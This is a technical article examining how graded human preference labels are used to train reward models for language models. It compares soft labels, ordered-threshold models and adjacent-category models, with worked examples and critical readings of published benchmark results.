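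Llama 2 allows a rough comparison because its annotators used nearly the same four grades. In log-odds, Apple's target gaps are 2 to 3.5 times as large as the gaps implied by the accuracies of Llama 2's reward model. Part of that difference comes from the reward model's mistakes, so Apple's targets could still be right.

A developer could measure this by showing a few hundred pairs from each grade to new annotators and counting how many choose the same response. This would give an average for each grade, but it wouldn't distinguish a "slightly better" pair on which everyone agrees from one on which people are nearly evenly split.

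### One assumption about the average label

Liu, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback*, give a theory for reading grades as probabilities. They turn each annotator's judgment into a number z between 0 and 1. With two levels, z is 1 if the annotator chooses A and 0 if they choose B. A third level, for ties, has z = ½, so the half-win rule is a special case of their method. Any further levels get other values between 0 and 1.

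Their one assumption, which they call marginal unbiasedness, is that the expected value of z equals the share of people who prefer A. This always holds when a randomly chosen annotator gives a binary label. If 80% of people prefer A, z is 1 with probability 0.8, so its expected value is 0.8.

The assumption is enough to recover the Bradley-Terry gap because the loss is linear in the label. For a given pair, the expected value of

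−z log σ(d) − (1 − z) log σ(−d)

depends on z only through its mean. If the mean is 0.8, the expected loss is lowest at d = log(0.8/0.2) = 1.39 whether annotators used two levels, three or fifty.

The noise in the labels changes. In an example from the paper, 80% of people prefer A, and annotators with three levels answer "A" with probability 0.6 and "tie" with probability 0.4. The mean is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × ½ = 0.8, matching the 80%. The table adds two cases that split the answers between the two nearest levels in the same way.

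| Levels available | Labels when 80% prefer A | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 1 | 80% at 1, 20% at 0 | 0.16 |
| 0, ½, 1 | 60% at 1, 40% at ½ | 0.06 |
| 0, ¼, ½, ¾, 1 | 20% at 1, 80% at ¾ | 0.01 |
| Any number | 100% at 0.8 | 0 |

If annotators really behave like this, three labels on the three-level scale estimate the share as precisely as eight binary labels.

Liu, Pan and colleagues also prove that finer labels lower the Rademacher complexity of the learning problem. Rademacher complexity measures how well a family of models can fit random noise. When it is low, a model's loss on its training pairs more reliably predicts its loss on new pairs. The proof also covers other losses and DPO. The result is a theoretical guarantee and does not estimate how much an actual reward model's accuracy will improve.

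Based on this theory, annotation guidelines could define "slightly better" to mean that 75% of people would prefer A, instead of leaving the term to each annotator's judgment. The label 0.75 would then have an agreed meaning.

Under the proposal, annotators predict other people's choices, which is one of the three readings of strength labels discussed earlier, and the labels no longer measure intensity. A response with an obvious spelling error should therefore lose by the widest possible grade, because hardly anyone would prefer it. If annotators followed the guideline perfectly, a large enough number of binary votes would provide all the information in their grades, but would cost more to collect.

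### Which annotators satisfy the assumption

Reading strength labels as probabilities fails for the consensus pair, where everyone answers "slightly better" for the same response. The true share who prefer that response is 1, but the average label is 0.75, so the fitted gap is 1.10.

Liu, Pan and colleagues defend the assumption by appealing to the wisdom of the crowd, the idea that individual estimates vary but their average is accurate. Averaging can't work for a pair where everyone prefers the same response, whatever the instructions, because the average should then be 1 and no label is higher than 1. If even one cautious annotator gives less than the strongest grade, the average falls below 1, and nobody can offset that by erring in the other direction.

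The next table applies Apple's probabilities to the consensus pair, the polarised pair (third row) and two other mixtures.

| Labels on the pair | Share choosing A | Average soft label | Fitted gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% "A slightly" | 1.00 | 0.75 | 1.10 |
| 60% "A slightly", 40% "B slightly" | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.20 |
| 60% "A significantly", 40% "B significantly" | 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.36 |
| 60% "A slightly", 40% "B significantly" | 0.60 | 0.47 | −0.12 |

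The polarised pair nearly satisfies the assumption, and would satisfy it exactly if "significantly better" had a label of 1. The second row shows a more common problem. If annotators on both sides report their own preferences with equal strength, the average label is closer to ½ than the share is, unless the split is even or every label is 0 or 1. To satisfy the assumption, the majority has to use stronger grades than the minority. People guessing at the general opinion might do that, but there is little reason to expect it from people reporting their own view.

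Ties are a simpler case of the same thing. The average stays right only if equally many people from each side declare a tie. In the example with a share of 80%, out of every 100 people, 20 who prefer A and all 20 who prefer B have to declare a tie. Annotators with a Rao-Kupper threshold don't behave like this. At a gap of 1 with α = ln 3, about 26 of the 73 people who would choose A declare a tie, but only 16 of the 27 who would choose B. The average label falls from 0.73 to 0.68, which is why the half-win rule fits a gap of 0.77.

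Soft labels can still be useful. A developer who thinks that strength labels measure intensity may want the consensus pair to have a larger fitted gap (1.10) than the polarised pair (0.36), since everyone gets a small improvement in the first and two fifths of people get something they strongly dislike in the second. The fitted gap is then a kind of average opinion on a scale that the developer chose, and one shouldn't read σ(d) as the share of people who prefer A.

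If the labels measure confidence, five independent labels for A should be much stronger evidence than one. The soft-label loss averages the labels instead of adding up the evidence, so five "slightly better" labels for A still give target odds of only 3 to 1.

### Experiments with generated labels

Liu, Pan and colleagues tested their theory in two experiments, neither of which used human grades. They took a preference probability for every pair from an existing reward model, treated it as the true share, and generated labels whose average matched it. This made the assumption true by construction, so the results cannot show whether people satisfy it.

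In the first experiment, they trained reward models from two small language models on four versions of the labels:

- binary labels, 0 and 1
- three levels, 0, 0.5 and 1
- five levels, 0, 0.2, 0.5, 0.8 and 1
- "oracle" labels, the exact probabilities from the labelling model

Liu, Pan and colleagues conclude that finer labels improved accuracy both on held-out pairs from the same source and on test data from elsewhere, but the improvement is clear only on the data from elsewhere. As the researchers note, the oracle version amounts to knowledge distillation, in which one model learns from another model's probabilities instead of its final answers. It is unsurprising that access to the exact probabilities helped at least somewhere.

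The mapping from the five-level labels to probabilities is also loose. The proposed guideline assigns 0.75 to "slightly better", but the experiment assigned it 0.8. This does no harm with generated labels, because the researchers can adjust how often each label occurs until the average is right. But a developer using human labels who changes the number from 0.75 to 0.8 raises the target gap from 1.10 to 1.39, and cannot control how often annotators choose each label to compensate.

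The second experiment varied the share of tied pairs in the training data from 0 to 100%. The researchers report that a certain proportion of ties improves the reward model. But results on test data from other sources are mixed, and for both language models, a training set with 50% ties did worse than one with none. At 100%, every target gap is zero, so the reward model cannot learn which response is preferred.

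The benefit over training without ties may also come partly from correcting overconfident labels, rather than from anything particular to ties. The labelling model's probability for the preferred response was always at least one half, and the procedure appears to give every untied pair a label of 1. If so, a training set without ties has an average label of 1 even where the true shares are well below that, which violates the assumption. Adding some ties would lower the average to a more realistic level.

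### Soft labels on human grades

Evidence from human grades comes from Afsharrad and colleagues, who used the soft-label loss as one of the baselines for their own method. They trained reward models on HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3 from three language models with seven or eight billion parameters. These are the average RewardBench scores, in per cent, for the three adjustments to the binary loss:

| Dataset and starting model | Margin | Weighted | Soft label |
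|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2, Llama | 80.2 | 75.7 | 72.2 |
| HelpSteer2, Mistral | 74.9 | 80.0 | 69.4 |
| HelpSteer2, Zephyr | 76.8 | 78.1 | 80.7 |
| HelpSteer3, Llama | 77.1 | 78.1 | 80.5 |
| HelpSteer3, Mistral | 72.7 | 75.6 | 69.9 |
| HelpSteer3, Zephyr | 70.7 | 73.0 | 70.0 |

Soft labels beat margins in two of the six comparisons, and in the same two on RM-Bench, a second test set. This neither supports nor refutes Apple's finding that soft labels work better than margins. With Llama, soft labels trailed margins by eight points on one dataset and led by more than three on the other. With HelpSteer2, they came last for two starting models and first for the third. No property of soft labels obviously explains this pattern, and much of it may well be variation between training runs. The researchers also trained for eight passes over the data, whereas NVIDIA and Meta stopped after one to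 avoid overfitting.

A loss that gives each grade its own target gap should produce gaps that track the grades. Afsharrad and colleagues checked this on 448 test pairs from HelpSteer2. They fitted cut points to the trained Llama models' gaps and used them to predict each pair's grade on the scale from −3 to +3. The soft-label model's predictions were off by 1.73 grades on average, compared with 2.18 for margins and 2.67 for weights. Soft labels therefore preserved more information about strength than the other two, but always predicting 0 would be off by less than 1.7 grades on average if the test pairs have the same mix of grades as the whole dataset.

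### Whether a reward model needs to predict ties

Liu, Pan and colleagues see their method as a reason not to use the Rao-Kupper or Davidson model. A reward model is used to score responses, and developers training a language model don't need to know how likely two responses are to tie. A tie model predicts that probability anyway and adds a parameter that the developer has to tune. Soft labels also handle any number of strength levels and leave the rest of the training process unchanged.

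This argument is strong for ties alone. The label ½ follows from symmetry, so it needs no tuning, and the DPO experiments with Davidson's model in effect tested half wins, with good results. By contrast, some training runs diverged when Guo and colleagues set their threshold too high.

The argument weakens once there are degrees of preference, because a developer then has to decide whether "slightly better" means 0.75 or 0.8. Apple had to choose four such numbers. Tie thresholds and the cut points between grades are also parameters, but training can learn them from the labels together with the rewards, as Afsharrad and colleagues do. The target probabilities in a soft-label loss can't be learned this way, because training would lower the loss by moving them all to 1, which would turn them back into ordinary binary labels.

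Besides predicting ties, a tie model determines what reward gap a developer infers from a given mix of wins, ties and losses.

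## Ordered thresholds learned from the labels

Rao and Kupper placed one threshold on each side of zero to separate wins, ties and losses. The ordered-threshold model adds more thresholds, called cut points, so that every grade on a rating form has its own probability. Training can fit the cut points together with the rewards, so nobody has to decide in advance how much stronger "better" is than "slightly better". Afsharrad and colleagues built reward models this way and compared them with models trained on margins, weights and soft labels.

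### From a noisy gap to seven grades

As in the Rao-Kupper model, an annotator perceives the reward gap d plus standard logistic noise. The cut points divide the range of perceived differences into intervals, one per grade, and the annotator gives the grade whose interval contains the perceived difference. Seven grades need six cut points. Suppose these lie at ±0.5, ±1.5 and ±3, and positive grades favour A, so +3 means A is much better.

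The perceived difference exceeds a cut c with probability σ(d − c). For a given grade, it has to exceed the cut below that grade but not the cut above it:

P(grade) = σ(d − lower cut) − σ(d − upper cut)

At a gap of 1, the perceived difference exceeds 0.5 with probability σ(0.5) = 0.62 and exceeds 1.5 with probability σ(−0.5) = 0.38. The grade +1 lies between these cuts, so its probability is 0.62 − 0.38 = 0.24. The top and bottom grades each have a cut on only one side.

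| Grade | Perceived difference | Probability at d = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| +3 | above 3 | 0.12 |
| +2 | 1.5 to 3 | 0.26 |
| +1 | 0.5 to 1.5 | 0.24 |
| 0 | −0.5 to 0.5 | 0.20 |
| −1 | −1.5 to −0.5 | 0.11 |
| −2 | −3 to −1.5 | 0.06 |
| −3 | below −3 | 0.02 |

Apart from rounding, these probabilities sum to 1, as they do at any gap. The values implied by the margin loss did not.

A single cut at zero gives two grades with probabilities σ(d) and σ(−d), which is the Bradley-Terry model. Cuts at −α and α give the Rao-Kupper model. A form with six grades and no tie has a cut at zero and two more on each side. The three grades in favour of A then have a combined probability of σ(d), so binarising the labels doesn't change the gap d that a model should learn, but the model can learn it less precisely.

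### How a middle grade holds the gap in place

The natural loss is −log P(grade). Its slope has a simple form:

slope = σ(d − lower cut) + σ(d − upper cut) − 1

The slope is zero when d is halfway between the two cuts, and training moves the gap toward that point from either side. The next table gives the push on the gap for the same cuts. A negative push makes the gap smaller.

| Grade | Gap with the lowest loss | Push at d = 0 | Push at d = 3 |
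|---|---|---|---|
| +3 | no finite value | 0.95 | 0.50 |
| +2 | 2.25 | 0.77 | −0.32 |
| +1 | 1.00 | 0.44 | −0.74 |
| 0 | 0.00 | 0.00 | −0.89 |

At a gap of 3, a "slightly better" label lowers the gap with a gradient of magnitude 0.74, compared with 0.20 under Apple's soft labels. A margin of 1 would still raise the gap. For the consensus pair, in which everyone calls A slightly better, the fitted gap is now 1 instead of infinite.

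For the top grade, the loss is −log σ(d − 3), which is the margin loss with a margin of 3. Llama 2's margin loss therefore treats every grade like the top one, with a lower cut and no upper cut. Having no upper cut for the top grade also avoids the ceiling that soft labels put on strong preferences.

### Two losses and two kinds of cuts

Afsharrad and colleagues call the loss above the negative log-likelihood loss. They also tested an all-threshold loss, which treats each cut as a separate yes-or-no question and adds up six logistic terms, one per cut. For a label of +1, the gap should be above four of the six cuts and below the other two. This loss doesn't give probabilities for the grades.

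The two losses differ most when the gap is far from the label. If the gap is 3 but the label is −3, both losses push the gap down. The likelihood loss does so with a gradient of 1.0, its maximum, and the all-threshold loss with a gradient of 5.2, because the gap is on the wrong side of nearly every cut. The larger gradient corrects large errors faster, but it also gives a mistaken label more influence.

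The printed all-threshold formula seems to contain an indexing error. It gives the labels 0 and +1 the same target interval and never uses the top interval as a target. If the code has the same error, the results for this loss are worse than they should be.

The cuts must stay in order, but an ordinary optimiser could move one past another. Afsharrad and colleagues prevent this by learning the distances between neighbouring cuts, and they write each distance as the exponential of an unrestricted number so that it is always positive. In the symmetric version, the negative cuts mirror the positive ones. The first positive cut is exp(a₁), the second is exp(a₂) above the first, and the third is exp(a₃) above the second. For example, cuts at 0.5, 1.5 and 3 correspond to a₁ = −0.69, a₂ = 0 and a₃ = 0.41.

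The free version learns all six cuts separately. Afsharrad and colleagues prove that the cuts must be symmetric if swapping the responses only reverses the sign of the grade. If the two responses appear in random order, asymmetric cuts can therefore only capture an effect of that order, such as a lean towards whichever response people read last. Afsharrad and colleagues motivate free cuts with biases such as loss aversion, and suggest that annotators might endorse a response less readily than they criticise one. Such biases would not make the cuts asymmetric in that case, because anyone who calls A much better has also called B much worse.

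### Why the scale runs away

The noise in the model has a fixed size, so training can raise the labels' probabilities by scaling up all the rewards and cuts. For example, if a pair has a reward gap of 1 and a label of +1, whose interval runs from 0.5 to 1.5, the label has a probability of 0.24. Doubling all rewards and cuts raises this to 0.46, and multiplying them by ten raises it to 0.99, although the gap is still in the middle of its interval.

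Afsharrad and colleagues prove that if every training pair has its gap in the right interval, scaling up the gaps and thresholds together always lowers the loss, so no finite solution is best. Pairs in the wrong interval counteract this, because their loss grows in proportion to the scale. But a large network can get most of its training pairs right. On HelpSteer3, the predicted grade was exactly right for about 85% of them late in training.

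Cuts and rewards kept growing throughout training unless the loss included a penalty, λ times the sum of the squared cuts. With the penalty, chosen responses in the evaluation data had rewards between about 0 and 2, and rejected ones between about −1 and −2. When λ was 0.1, the cuts jumped suddenly between stable periods. Rewards were unreliable during the jumps, so the researchers excluded checkpoints saved then.

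A developer therefore still has to choose λ by hand, and its useful values ranged from 0.1 to 5 depending on the model and dataset. The penalty also pulls the cuts towards zero, so the distances between them depend partly on λ and are weaker evidence about annotators than Afsharrad and colleagues suggest. Nor does the penalty bound every reward gap, since a larger gap always lowers the loss on a correctly ranked +3 pair.

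### An outline for DPO

Afsharrad and colleagues only outline how to use ordered thresholds in DPO and leave experiments for later work. They replace d with DPO's own reward gap, β times the difference of log-ratios, and keep the two losses, the cuts and the penalty the same.

In DPO, the effect of a fixed margin depends heavily on β, a problem that learned cuts could solve. Training starts with every gap at zero, so the best initial cuts reproduce how often each grade occurs. With the label shares in HelpSteer2-Preference, the inner cuts would be at about ±0.45 and the next ones at about ±1.25. The cuts could then move as the gaps spread out. However, the penalty acts on the same scale, so λ might need a new value whenever β changes.

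### Benchmark scores

The soft-label scores given earlier come from a larger comparison across 12 settings, which combine three starting models, two training datasets and two test sets (RewardBench and RM-Bench). Wang and colleagues, who created HelpSteer3-Preference, consider RewardBench nearly saturated because the best models score above 95%. They recommend RM-Bench instead, where the best earlier model reached only 70.1%.

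The table compares the ordinal methods with the best of the three adjusted binary losses in each setting. Scores are percentages.

| Test set, training data, starting model | Best adjusted binary loss | Likelihood, symmetric cuts | Likelihood, free cuts | All-threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench, HelpSteer2, Llama | 80.2 (margin) | **84.3** | 80.9 | 82.0 |
| RewardBench, HelpSteer2, Mistral | **80.0** (weighted) | 77.9 | 76.7 | 78.3 |
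| RewardBench, HelpSteer2, Zephyr | **80.7** (soft label) | 76.8 | 77.7 | 79.2 |
| RewardBench, HelpSteer3, Llama | 80.5 (soft label) | **80.7** | 76.5 | 76.4 |
| RewardBench, HelpSteer3, Mistral | **75.6** (weighted) | 74.9 | 70.4 | 68.7 |
| RewardBench, HelpSteer3, Zephyr | 73.0 (weighted) | **76.4** | 68.5 | 67.4 |
| RM-Bench, HelpSteer2, Llama | 65.7 (margin) | 65.1 | 61.6 | **65.8** |
| RM-Bench, HelpSteer2, Mistral | 63.0 (weighted) | **64.7** | 58.0 | 60.1 |
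| RM-Bench, HelpSteer2, Zephyr | 62.7 (soft label) | **63.7** | 57.3 | 61.4 |
| RM-Bench, HelpSteer3, Llama | 67.3 (weighted) | **67.6** | 66.6 | 64.8 |
| RM-Bench, HelpSteer3, Mistral | **62.0** (margin) | 60.1 | 60.8 | 56.5 |
| RM-Bench, HelpSteer3, Zephyr | 60.9 (margin) | **61.5** | 56.3 | 55.3 |

The likelihood loss with symmetric cuts has the best score in 7 of the 12 settings. Its practical advantage is larger than that count suggests, because a developer can't know beforehand which binary loss will do best. Averaged over the six models, it scores 78.5 on RewardBench, against 76.8 for weights, the best of the binary losses. On RM-Bench it scores 63.8, against 62.8 for margins.

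The other two ordinal methods did worse than weights on average on both test sets, which is hard to explain if the benefit comes from modelling the grades properly. Free cuts use the same probability model as symmetric cuts and add only three parameters to a network with billions. If human preferences are symmetric, as Afsharrad and colleagues infer from the advantage of symmetric cuts, free cuts should end up nearly symmetric too, and the two models should score about the same. But on HelpSteer3 with Zephyr, their RewardBench scores differ by almost eight points, which more likely comes from how training went.

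Afsharrad and colleagues used a single random seed, so the table can't show how much scores vary between runs. Two comparisons suggest that they vary a lot. Zephyr-7B is derived from Mistral-7B, yet the soft-label loss on HelpSteer2 scored 80.7 on RewardBench with one and 69.4 with the other. The paper also gives two sets of RM-Bench results for the symmetric model trained from Llama on uncorrupted HelpSteer2 labels. The total scores are close, at 65.1 and 65.4, but the scores on the hard subset are 48.7 and 41.8.

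These comparisons omit plain Bradley-Terry, so the table doesn't show whether ordered thresholds beat a model that ignores strength. Beating the margin loss doesn't establish this, because in NVIDIA's comparison the margin loss did no better than the plain loss from the ordinary starting point.

### Predicting the grade

An ordered-threshold model can also predict how strong a preference is. The next table adds the symmetric model to the earlier test on 448 HelpSteer2 pairs, in which Afsharrad and colleagues fitted thresholds to the score gaps of already trained binary models. The bottom row is calculated from the label shares and standard deviation that Wang and colleagues report for all of HelpSteer2-Preference.

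| Method | Average error in grades | Exact grade | Within one grade | Within two grades |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted, cuts fitted afterwards | 2.67 | 10.9% | 37.1% | 44.0% |
| Margin, cuts fitted afterwards | 2.18 | 16.1% | 48.7% | 59.6% |
| Soft label, cuts fitted afterwards | 1.73 | 12.9% | 47.8% | 78.1% |
| Symmetric cuts learned with the rewards | 1.06 | 29.7% | 72.5% | 92.9% |
| Always answering 0 | about 1.4 | 22% | 55% | 83% |

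Learning the cuts together with the rewards clearly gave the best predictions. The improvement over always answering 0 was smaller, at about 17 percentage points for predictions within one grade and 8 for exact predictions.

The three binary models did worse than a constant answer on every measure, which suggests a problem with how the cuts were fitted. Afsharrad and colleagues fitted them to the gaps on the training pairs, after the network had trained on those pairs five times. The gaps on new pairs can look different. The fitting also included no scale factor, although each loss produces rewards on its own scale. A fairer test would have fitted the cuts and a scale factor on fresh pairs. Until someone does this, the claim that fitting cuts afterwards can't recover strength information is unproven.

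The paper's introduction reports a higher figure for held-out data, with about 85% of predictions within one grade. This figure comes from the HelpSteer3 validation set, where about 55% of predictions were exactly right. The researchers used accuracy on this set to choose which checkpoint to keep, so its pairs were not entirely held out.

The two datasets also differ in difficulty. In most of HelpSteer3, the labels cluster near −2 and +2. A model that only ever answered −2 or +2 would be within one grade whenever it got the direction right and the label wasn't 0. Accuracy within one grade therefore measures direction more than strength on such data, and accuracy on the exact grade is more informative.

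### The size of the errors

Only one experiment includes plain Bradley-Terry. Afsharrad and colleagues trained it and the symmetric model from Llama on HelpSteer2, then tested both on RewardBench. Plain Bradley-Terry ranked 433 pairs the wrong way round and the symmetric model 282, or 35% fewer. In these pairs, the rejected response's reward exceeded the chosen one's by an average of 3.827 for Bradley-Terry and 0.501 for the symmetric model. The largest gaps were around 20 for Bradley-Terry, while those for the symmetric model stayed below about 2.5.

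Afsharrad and colleagues conclude that the symmetric model is much better calibrated and safer to use in reinforcement learning. But the size of a model's errors depends on the scale of its rewards. Dividing all the rewards by ten would shrink the average error by 90% without changing any rankings. The penalty on the thresholds keeps the symmetric model's rewards within a few points of zero, while the plain loss doesn't limit rewards this way.

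Reward scale alone doesn't affect the outcome of RLHF either, if the developer adjusts the penalty strength β to match. The best policy depends on reward divided by β, so dividing both by ten leaves it unchanged. Dividing each model's errors by its typical reward gap on correctly ranked pairs would give a fair comparison, but the paper doesn't report this.

The number of errors doesn't depend on scale, so it is better evidence that strength labels helped. But it comes from one run of each method and doesn't fit the main results. RewardBench has 2,985 pairs, so 282 errors mean an accuracy of 90.6%. The main results for the same training setup are 94.1% on Chat, 72.8% on Chat-Hard, 89.7% on Safety and 80.4% on Reasoning. At those rates, overall accuracy could be 90.6% only if about three quarters or more of the pairs were in Chat and Safety, which together contain only a little over a third.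 The experiment may have used a different checkpoint or only part of the test set.

### Training on corrupted labels

Afsharrad and colleagues also corrupted some or all of the HelpSteer2 labels before training the symmetric model from Llama. In one test, they moved each of these labels one grade up or down at random, leaving it in place if it was already at the end of the scale. In the other, they replaced each affected label with a grade drawn at random from all seven.

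| Labels corrupted | One-grade shift, RewardBench | One-grade shift, RM-Bench | Random grade, RewardBench | Random grade, RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.3 | 65.4 | 84.3 | 65.4 |
| 25% | 82.8 | 67.3 | 80.4 | 65.5 |
| 50% | 82.9 | 66.9 | 75.7 | 62.9 |
| 75% | 80.8 | 65.5 | 72.2 | 59.7 |
| 100% | 84.6 | 64.7 | 53.2 | 45.2 |

Shifting the labels by one grade had almost no lasting effect, even when the shift applied to the whole dataset. Such a shift can turn +1 into 0 or +2, but it can't reverse a preference. The result shows that the method is robust, but also that both benchmarks depend little on the exact strength of the labels, since they check only which response gets the higher reward.

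Predictions of the grade on clean validation pairs also changed little. This is more impressive, but the shifts were equally likely to go up or down, so they should roughly cancel out across similar pairs. Afsharrad and colleagues call the shifts systematic and say the cuts absorb annotators' biases. They didn't test a systematic bias, such as an annotator who always grades one step too strongly.

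The RewardBench scores under shifted labels range from 80.8 to 84.6 with no clear trend. If the shifts make no difference, this range roughly shows how much scores vary between runs. Many of the differences between methods in the main results are no larger than this range.

Random grades did more harm, since they often reversed the preference. Replacing a quarter of the labels lowered RewardBench accuracy by about four points and didn't change RM-Bench accuracy. Replacing all of them brought both scores close to chance. The researchers didn't train with any of the binary losses on corrupted labels, so the experiment can't show whether ordered thresholds handle noise better.

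### How new the method is

Afsharrad and colleagues call their work "the first principled mathematical framework" for using graded preferences in reward model training. They credit ordinal regression to earlier statisticians but write that nobody had applied it to preference learning.

The probability model is much older, and *Models for Paired Comparison Data* (Cattelan, 2012) reviews its history. Glenn and David published a three-grade version with normally distributed noise in 1960, and Rao and Kupper followed with a logistic version in 1967. In 1992, Alan Agresti showed how to apply the general model, including its symmetric cuts, to comparisons with any number of grades. By 1997, Böckenholt and Dillon had applied a five-grade model to taste tests of drinks and preferences between cigarette brands. *Statistical inference for pairwise comparison models* (2024) works through a four-grade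 version and shows how the errors in its maximum-likelihood estimates behave in large samples.

*On the Consistency of Ordinal Regression Methods* (2014) lists the likelihood loss as the proportional odds model, which Peter McCullagh published in 1980. It traces versions of the all-threshold loss to machine-learning papers from 2005 and 2006.

Adding a threshold can change the estimates very little when ties are uncommon, as in one of Cattelan's examples. In a study of exchange programmes, 303 students in Vienna compared six universities in pairs and reported no preference about 11% of the time. Cattelan first counted these answers as half a win for each university, then fitted a model with a threshold. London's score relative to Stockholm's changed from 0.982 to 0.998, and Paris's from 0.561 to 0.566. The ranking stayed the same and the standard errors shrank slightly.

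Research on language models had also come close. Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024) had proposed the framework that treats grades as probabilities, though it doesn't model how likely each grade is. *Diverging Preferences*, also from 2024, came even closer. It trained a reward model on strength labels by dividing a noisy reward gap at ±0.5 and ±1.5, which gives five grades. The cuts were set by hand, and the network predicted how much the noise varies from one response to another.

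It would be easier to defend the narrower claim that Afsharrad and colleagues combined an old statistical model with a modern reward model, learned the thresholds and the rewards together, and found a way to control the scale. This is useful engineering that is absent from the earlier work on language models in these sources.

### What the model still assumes

The model assumes that every annotator uses the same cuts. HelpSteer3-Preference gives reason to doubt this, since annotators from Scale AI hedged less often than those from the other vendor, Translated. With one set of cuts for the whole dataset, the model can explain the difference only by larger reward gaps in the Scale AI subsets. If Scale AI merely encouraged its annotators to make stronger judgments, which Wang and colleagues consider possible, those gaps will be too large compared with the ones on multilingual prompts.

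Statisticians already have models for this problem. Cattelan describes some that give each group of consumers its own cuts and others that let the cuts vary by judge. With symmetric cuts, a separate set for each vendor would add only three parameters per vendor.

A 0 in the HelpSteer labels stands for a split vote. The ordered-threshold model treats it as one person seeing almost no difference between the two responses, so the thresholds it learns partly reflect NVIDIA's averaging rule. A model of the individual answers would have six grades and a threshold at zero.

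The model also assumes the noise has the same spread for every pair. With the cuts from the seven-grade example, it can never assign +1 a probability above 0.24, even for the consensus pair, which every annotator grades +1. The fitted gap of 1 is reasonable, but the model predicts far too much disagreement.

The polarised pair is a worse problem, because the perceived differences are supposed to form a single peak around the gap. In that pair, 60% of annotators answer +3 and 40% answer −3. With the same cuts, the best-fitting gap is 2.32, which gives these probabilities:

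| Grade | Annotators | Model at d = 2.32 |
|---|---|---|
| +3 | 60% | 34% |
| +2 | 0% | 36% |
| +1 | 0% | 17% |
| 0 | 0% | 8% |
| −1 | 0% | 3% |
| −2 | 0% | 2% |
| −3 | 40% | 0.5% |

The model assigns the highest probability to a grade that nobody chose and almost none to the answer that 40% of people gave. Moving the cuts closer to zero would put more probability on the extreme grades, but the same cuts apply to every other pair in the dataset.

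*Diverging Preferences* reports that in 15% of HelpSteer2 pairs, some annotators significantly preferred one response while others significantly preferred the other. The share was 11% in MultiPref, which has four annotators per pair. The experiments with ordered thresholds hardly test such disagreement, because NVIDIA dropped many of the most divided pairs and gave each remaining pair a single overall label.

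## Models in which each grade shifts the odds

The adjacent-category model assumes that the log-odds of a grade over the one below it rise in proportion to the reward gap d, at the same rate for every pair of neighbouring grades. It is simpler to estimate than an ordered-threshold model because it doesn't need a cut point between each pair. The same formula works for a slider.

### One rule for every step

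Number the grades so that positive ones favour A and 0 is a tie. The model is

P(grade k) ∝ f(k) × e^(kd/2)

The sign ∝ means "proportional to", so dividing each value by the sum over all grades gives the probabilities. The weight f(k) reflects how often annotators use grade k when two responses are equally good. It is the same for +k and −k if the order of the responses doesn't matter. Each step up the scale adds d/2 to the log-odds.

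Halving d in the exponent keeps it on the same scale as in the simpler models. With only the grades −1 and +1, the odds that A wins are e^(d/2) to e^(−d/2), so A wins with probability σ(d), as in Bradley-Terry. Adding a grade 0 with weight ν and giving the other two grades weight 1 produces Davidson's odds.

Agresti (1992), in *Analysis of Ordinal Paired Comparison Data*, sets out the form for any number of grades. He imagines a judge choosing between two neighbouring grades based on the items' difference in merit plus random noise, with the same rule for every neighbouring pair. Xu, Zhang and Wang (2025), in *When Less Is More*, credit him with the model, but in their own alternative the difference in merit affects a label's direction and not its strength.

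A +1 is e^d times as likely as a −1, a +2 is e^(2d) times as likely as a −2, and a +3 is e^(3d) times as likely as a −3. Dittrich, Hatzinger and Katzenbeisser (2004), in *A log-linear approach for modelling ordinal paired comparison data*, call this a power relationship and apply the model to people's motives for starting a PhD.

### A five-grade example

Suppose a form has five grades and f gives the two extreme grades half the weight of the others.

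| Grade | f | d = 0 | d = 1 | d = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +2 | 1 | 12.5% | 28.3% | 63.7% |
| +1 | 2 | 25.0% | 34.4% | 28.4% |
| 0 | 2 | 25.0% | 20.8% | 6.3% |
| −1 | 2 | 25.0% | 12.6% | 1.4% |
| −2 | 1 | 12.5% | 3.8% | 0.2% |

At d = 1, each step up multiplies the odds by e^(1/2), or 1.65. The odds of +1 against 0 go from 1 to 1.65, and the odds of +2 against +1 go from 0.5 to 0.82.

Apart from a constant, the loss for a label k is

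loss = log[sum of f(j) e^(jd/2) over all grades j] − kd/2

The slope of the loss at a gap of d is half the difference between the model's average grade at d and the label. A +1 label therefore raises the gap when d is below 1.51, where the average grade is 1, and lowers any larger gap. A +2 label always raises the gap, because the average grade never reaches 2.

For the consensus pair, in which everyone answers +1, the fitted gap is thus 1.51. At that gap, the model gives +1 a probability of only 36% and +2 a probability of 38%. Like the threshold model with fixed cuts, it can't represent complete agreement on a middle grade.

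### Why the totals are enough

The label k appears in the loss only in the term kd/2, where d is the reward of A minus the reward of B. Summed over a dataset, these terms multiply each item's reward by half its total, which is the sum of its signed grades, with a +2 for A counting as −2 for B. The rest of the loss depends on which pairs were compared, not on how people answered. If f is fixed, two datasets with the same comparisons and the same totals therefore give the same estimates. At the best fit without a prior, each item's expected total under the model equals its observed total.

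In the binary case, the totals are win counts. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) recounts a 1963 proof that Bradley-Terry is the only model in which these counts contain all the information about strength. Suppose K beats L, L beats M and M beats K. Reversing all three results leaves every win count unchanged. If the counts contain all the information about strength, the reversal can't change the probability of the data. The log-odds around the cycle must then sum to zero, which is possible for every cycle only if each log-odds is a difference between two scores.

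The threshold family lacks this property. Take two pairs with ten labels each:

- six annotators answer +2 and four answer −2
- four annotators answer +1 and six answer 0

Both sets of labels sum to 4, so the adjacent-category model from the example fits the same gap, 0.54, to both. A threshold model with cuts at ±0.5 and ±1.5 fits different gaps, 1.02 and 0.40.

The first of these pairs is the polarised pair on a five-grade scale. If grades measure intensity and "significantly better" is worth twice as much as "slightly better", the total is the net benefit of A over B, so ignoring the disagreement makes sense. It makes less sense if grades measure confidence, because four hesitant votes for A with none against are better evidence than a confident 6–4 split.

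Most responses in a reward-model dataset appear in only one comparison, so totals per response are of little use. But the loss is still linear in the label, so for a pair with several labels, only their average and their number matter. Under this model, NVIDIA's averaging of three judgments would lose no information, but its rounding and its removal of outlying labels would. A developer with the raw data could train on an unrounded average such as 1.33.

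### Typewriter ribbons and soft drinks

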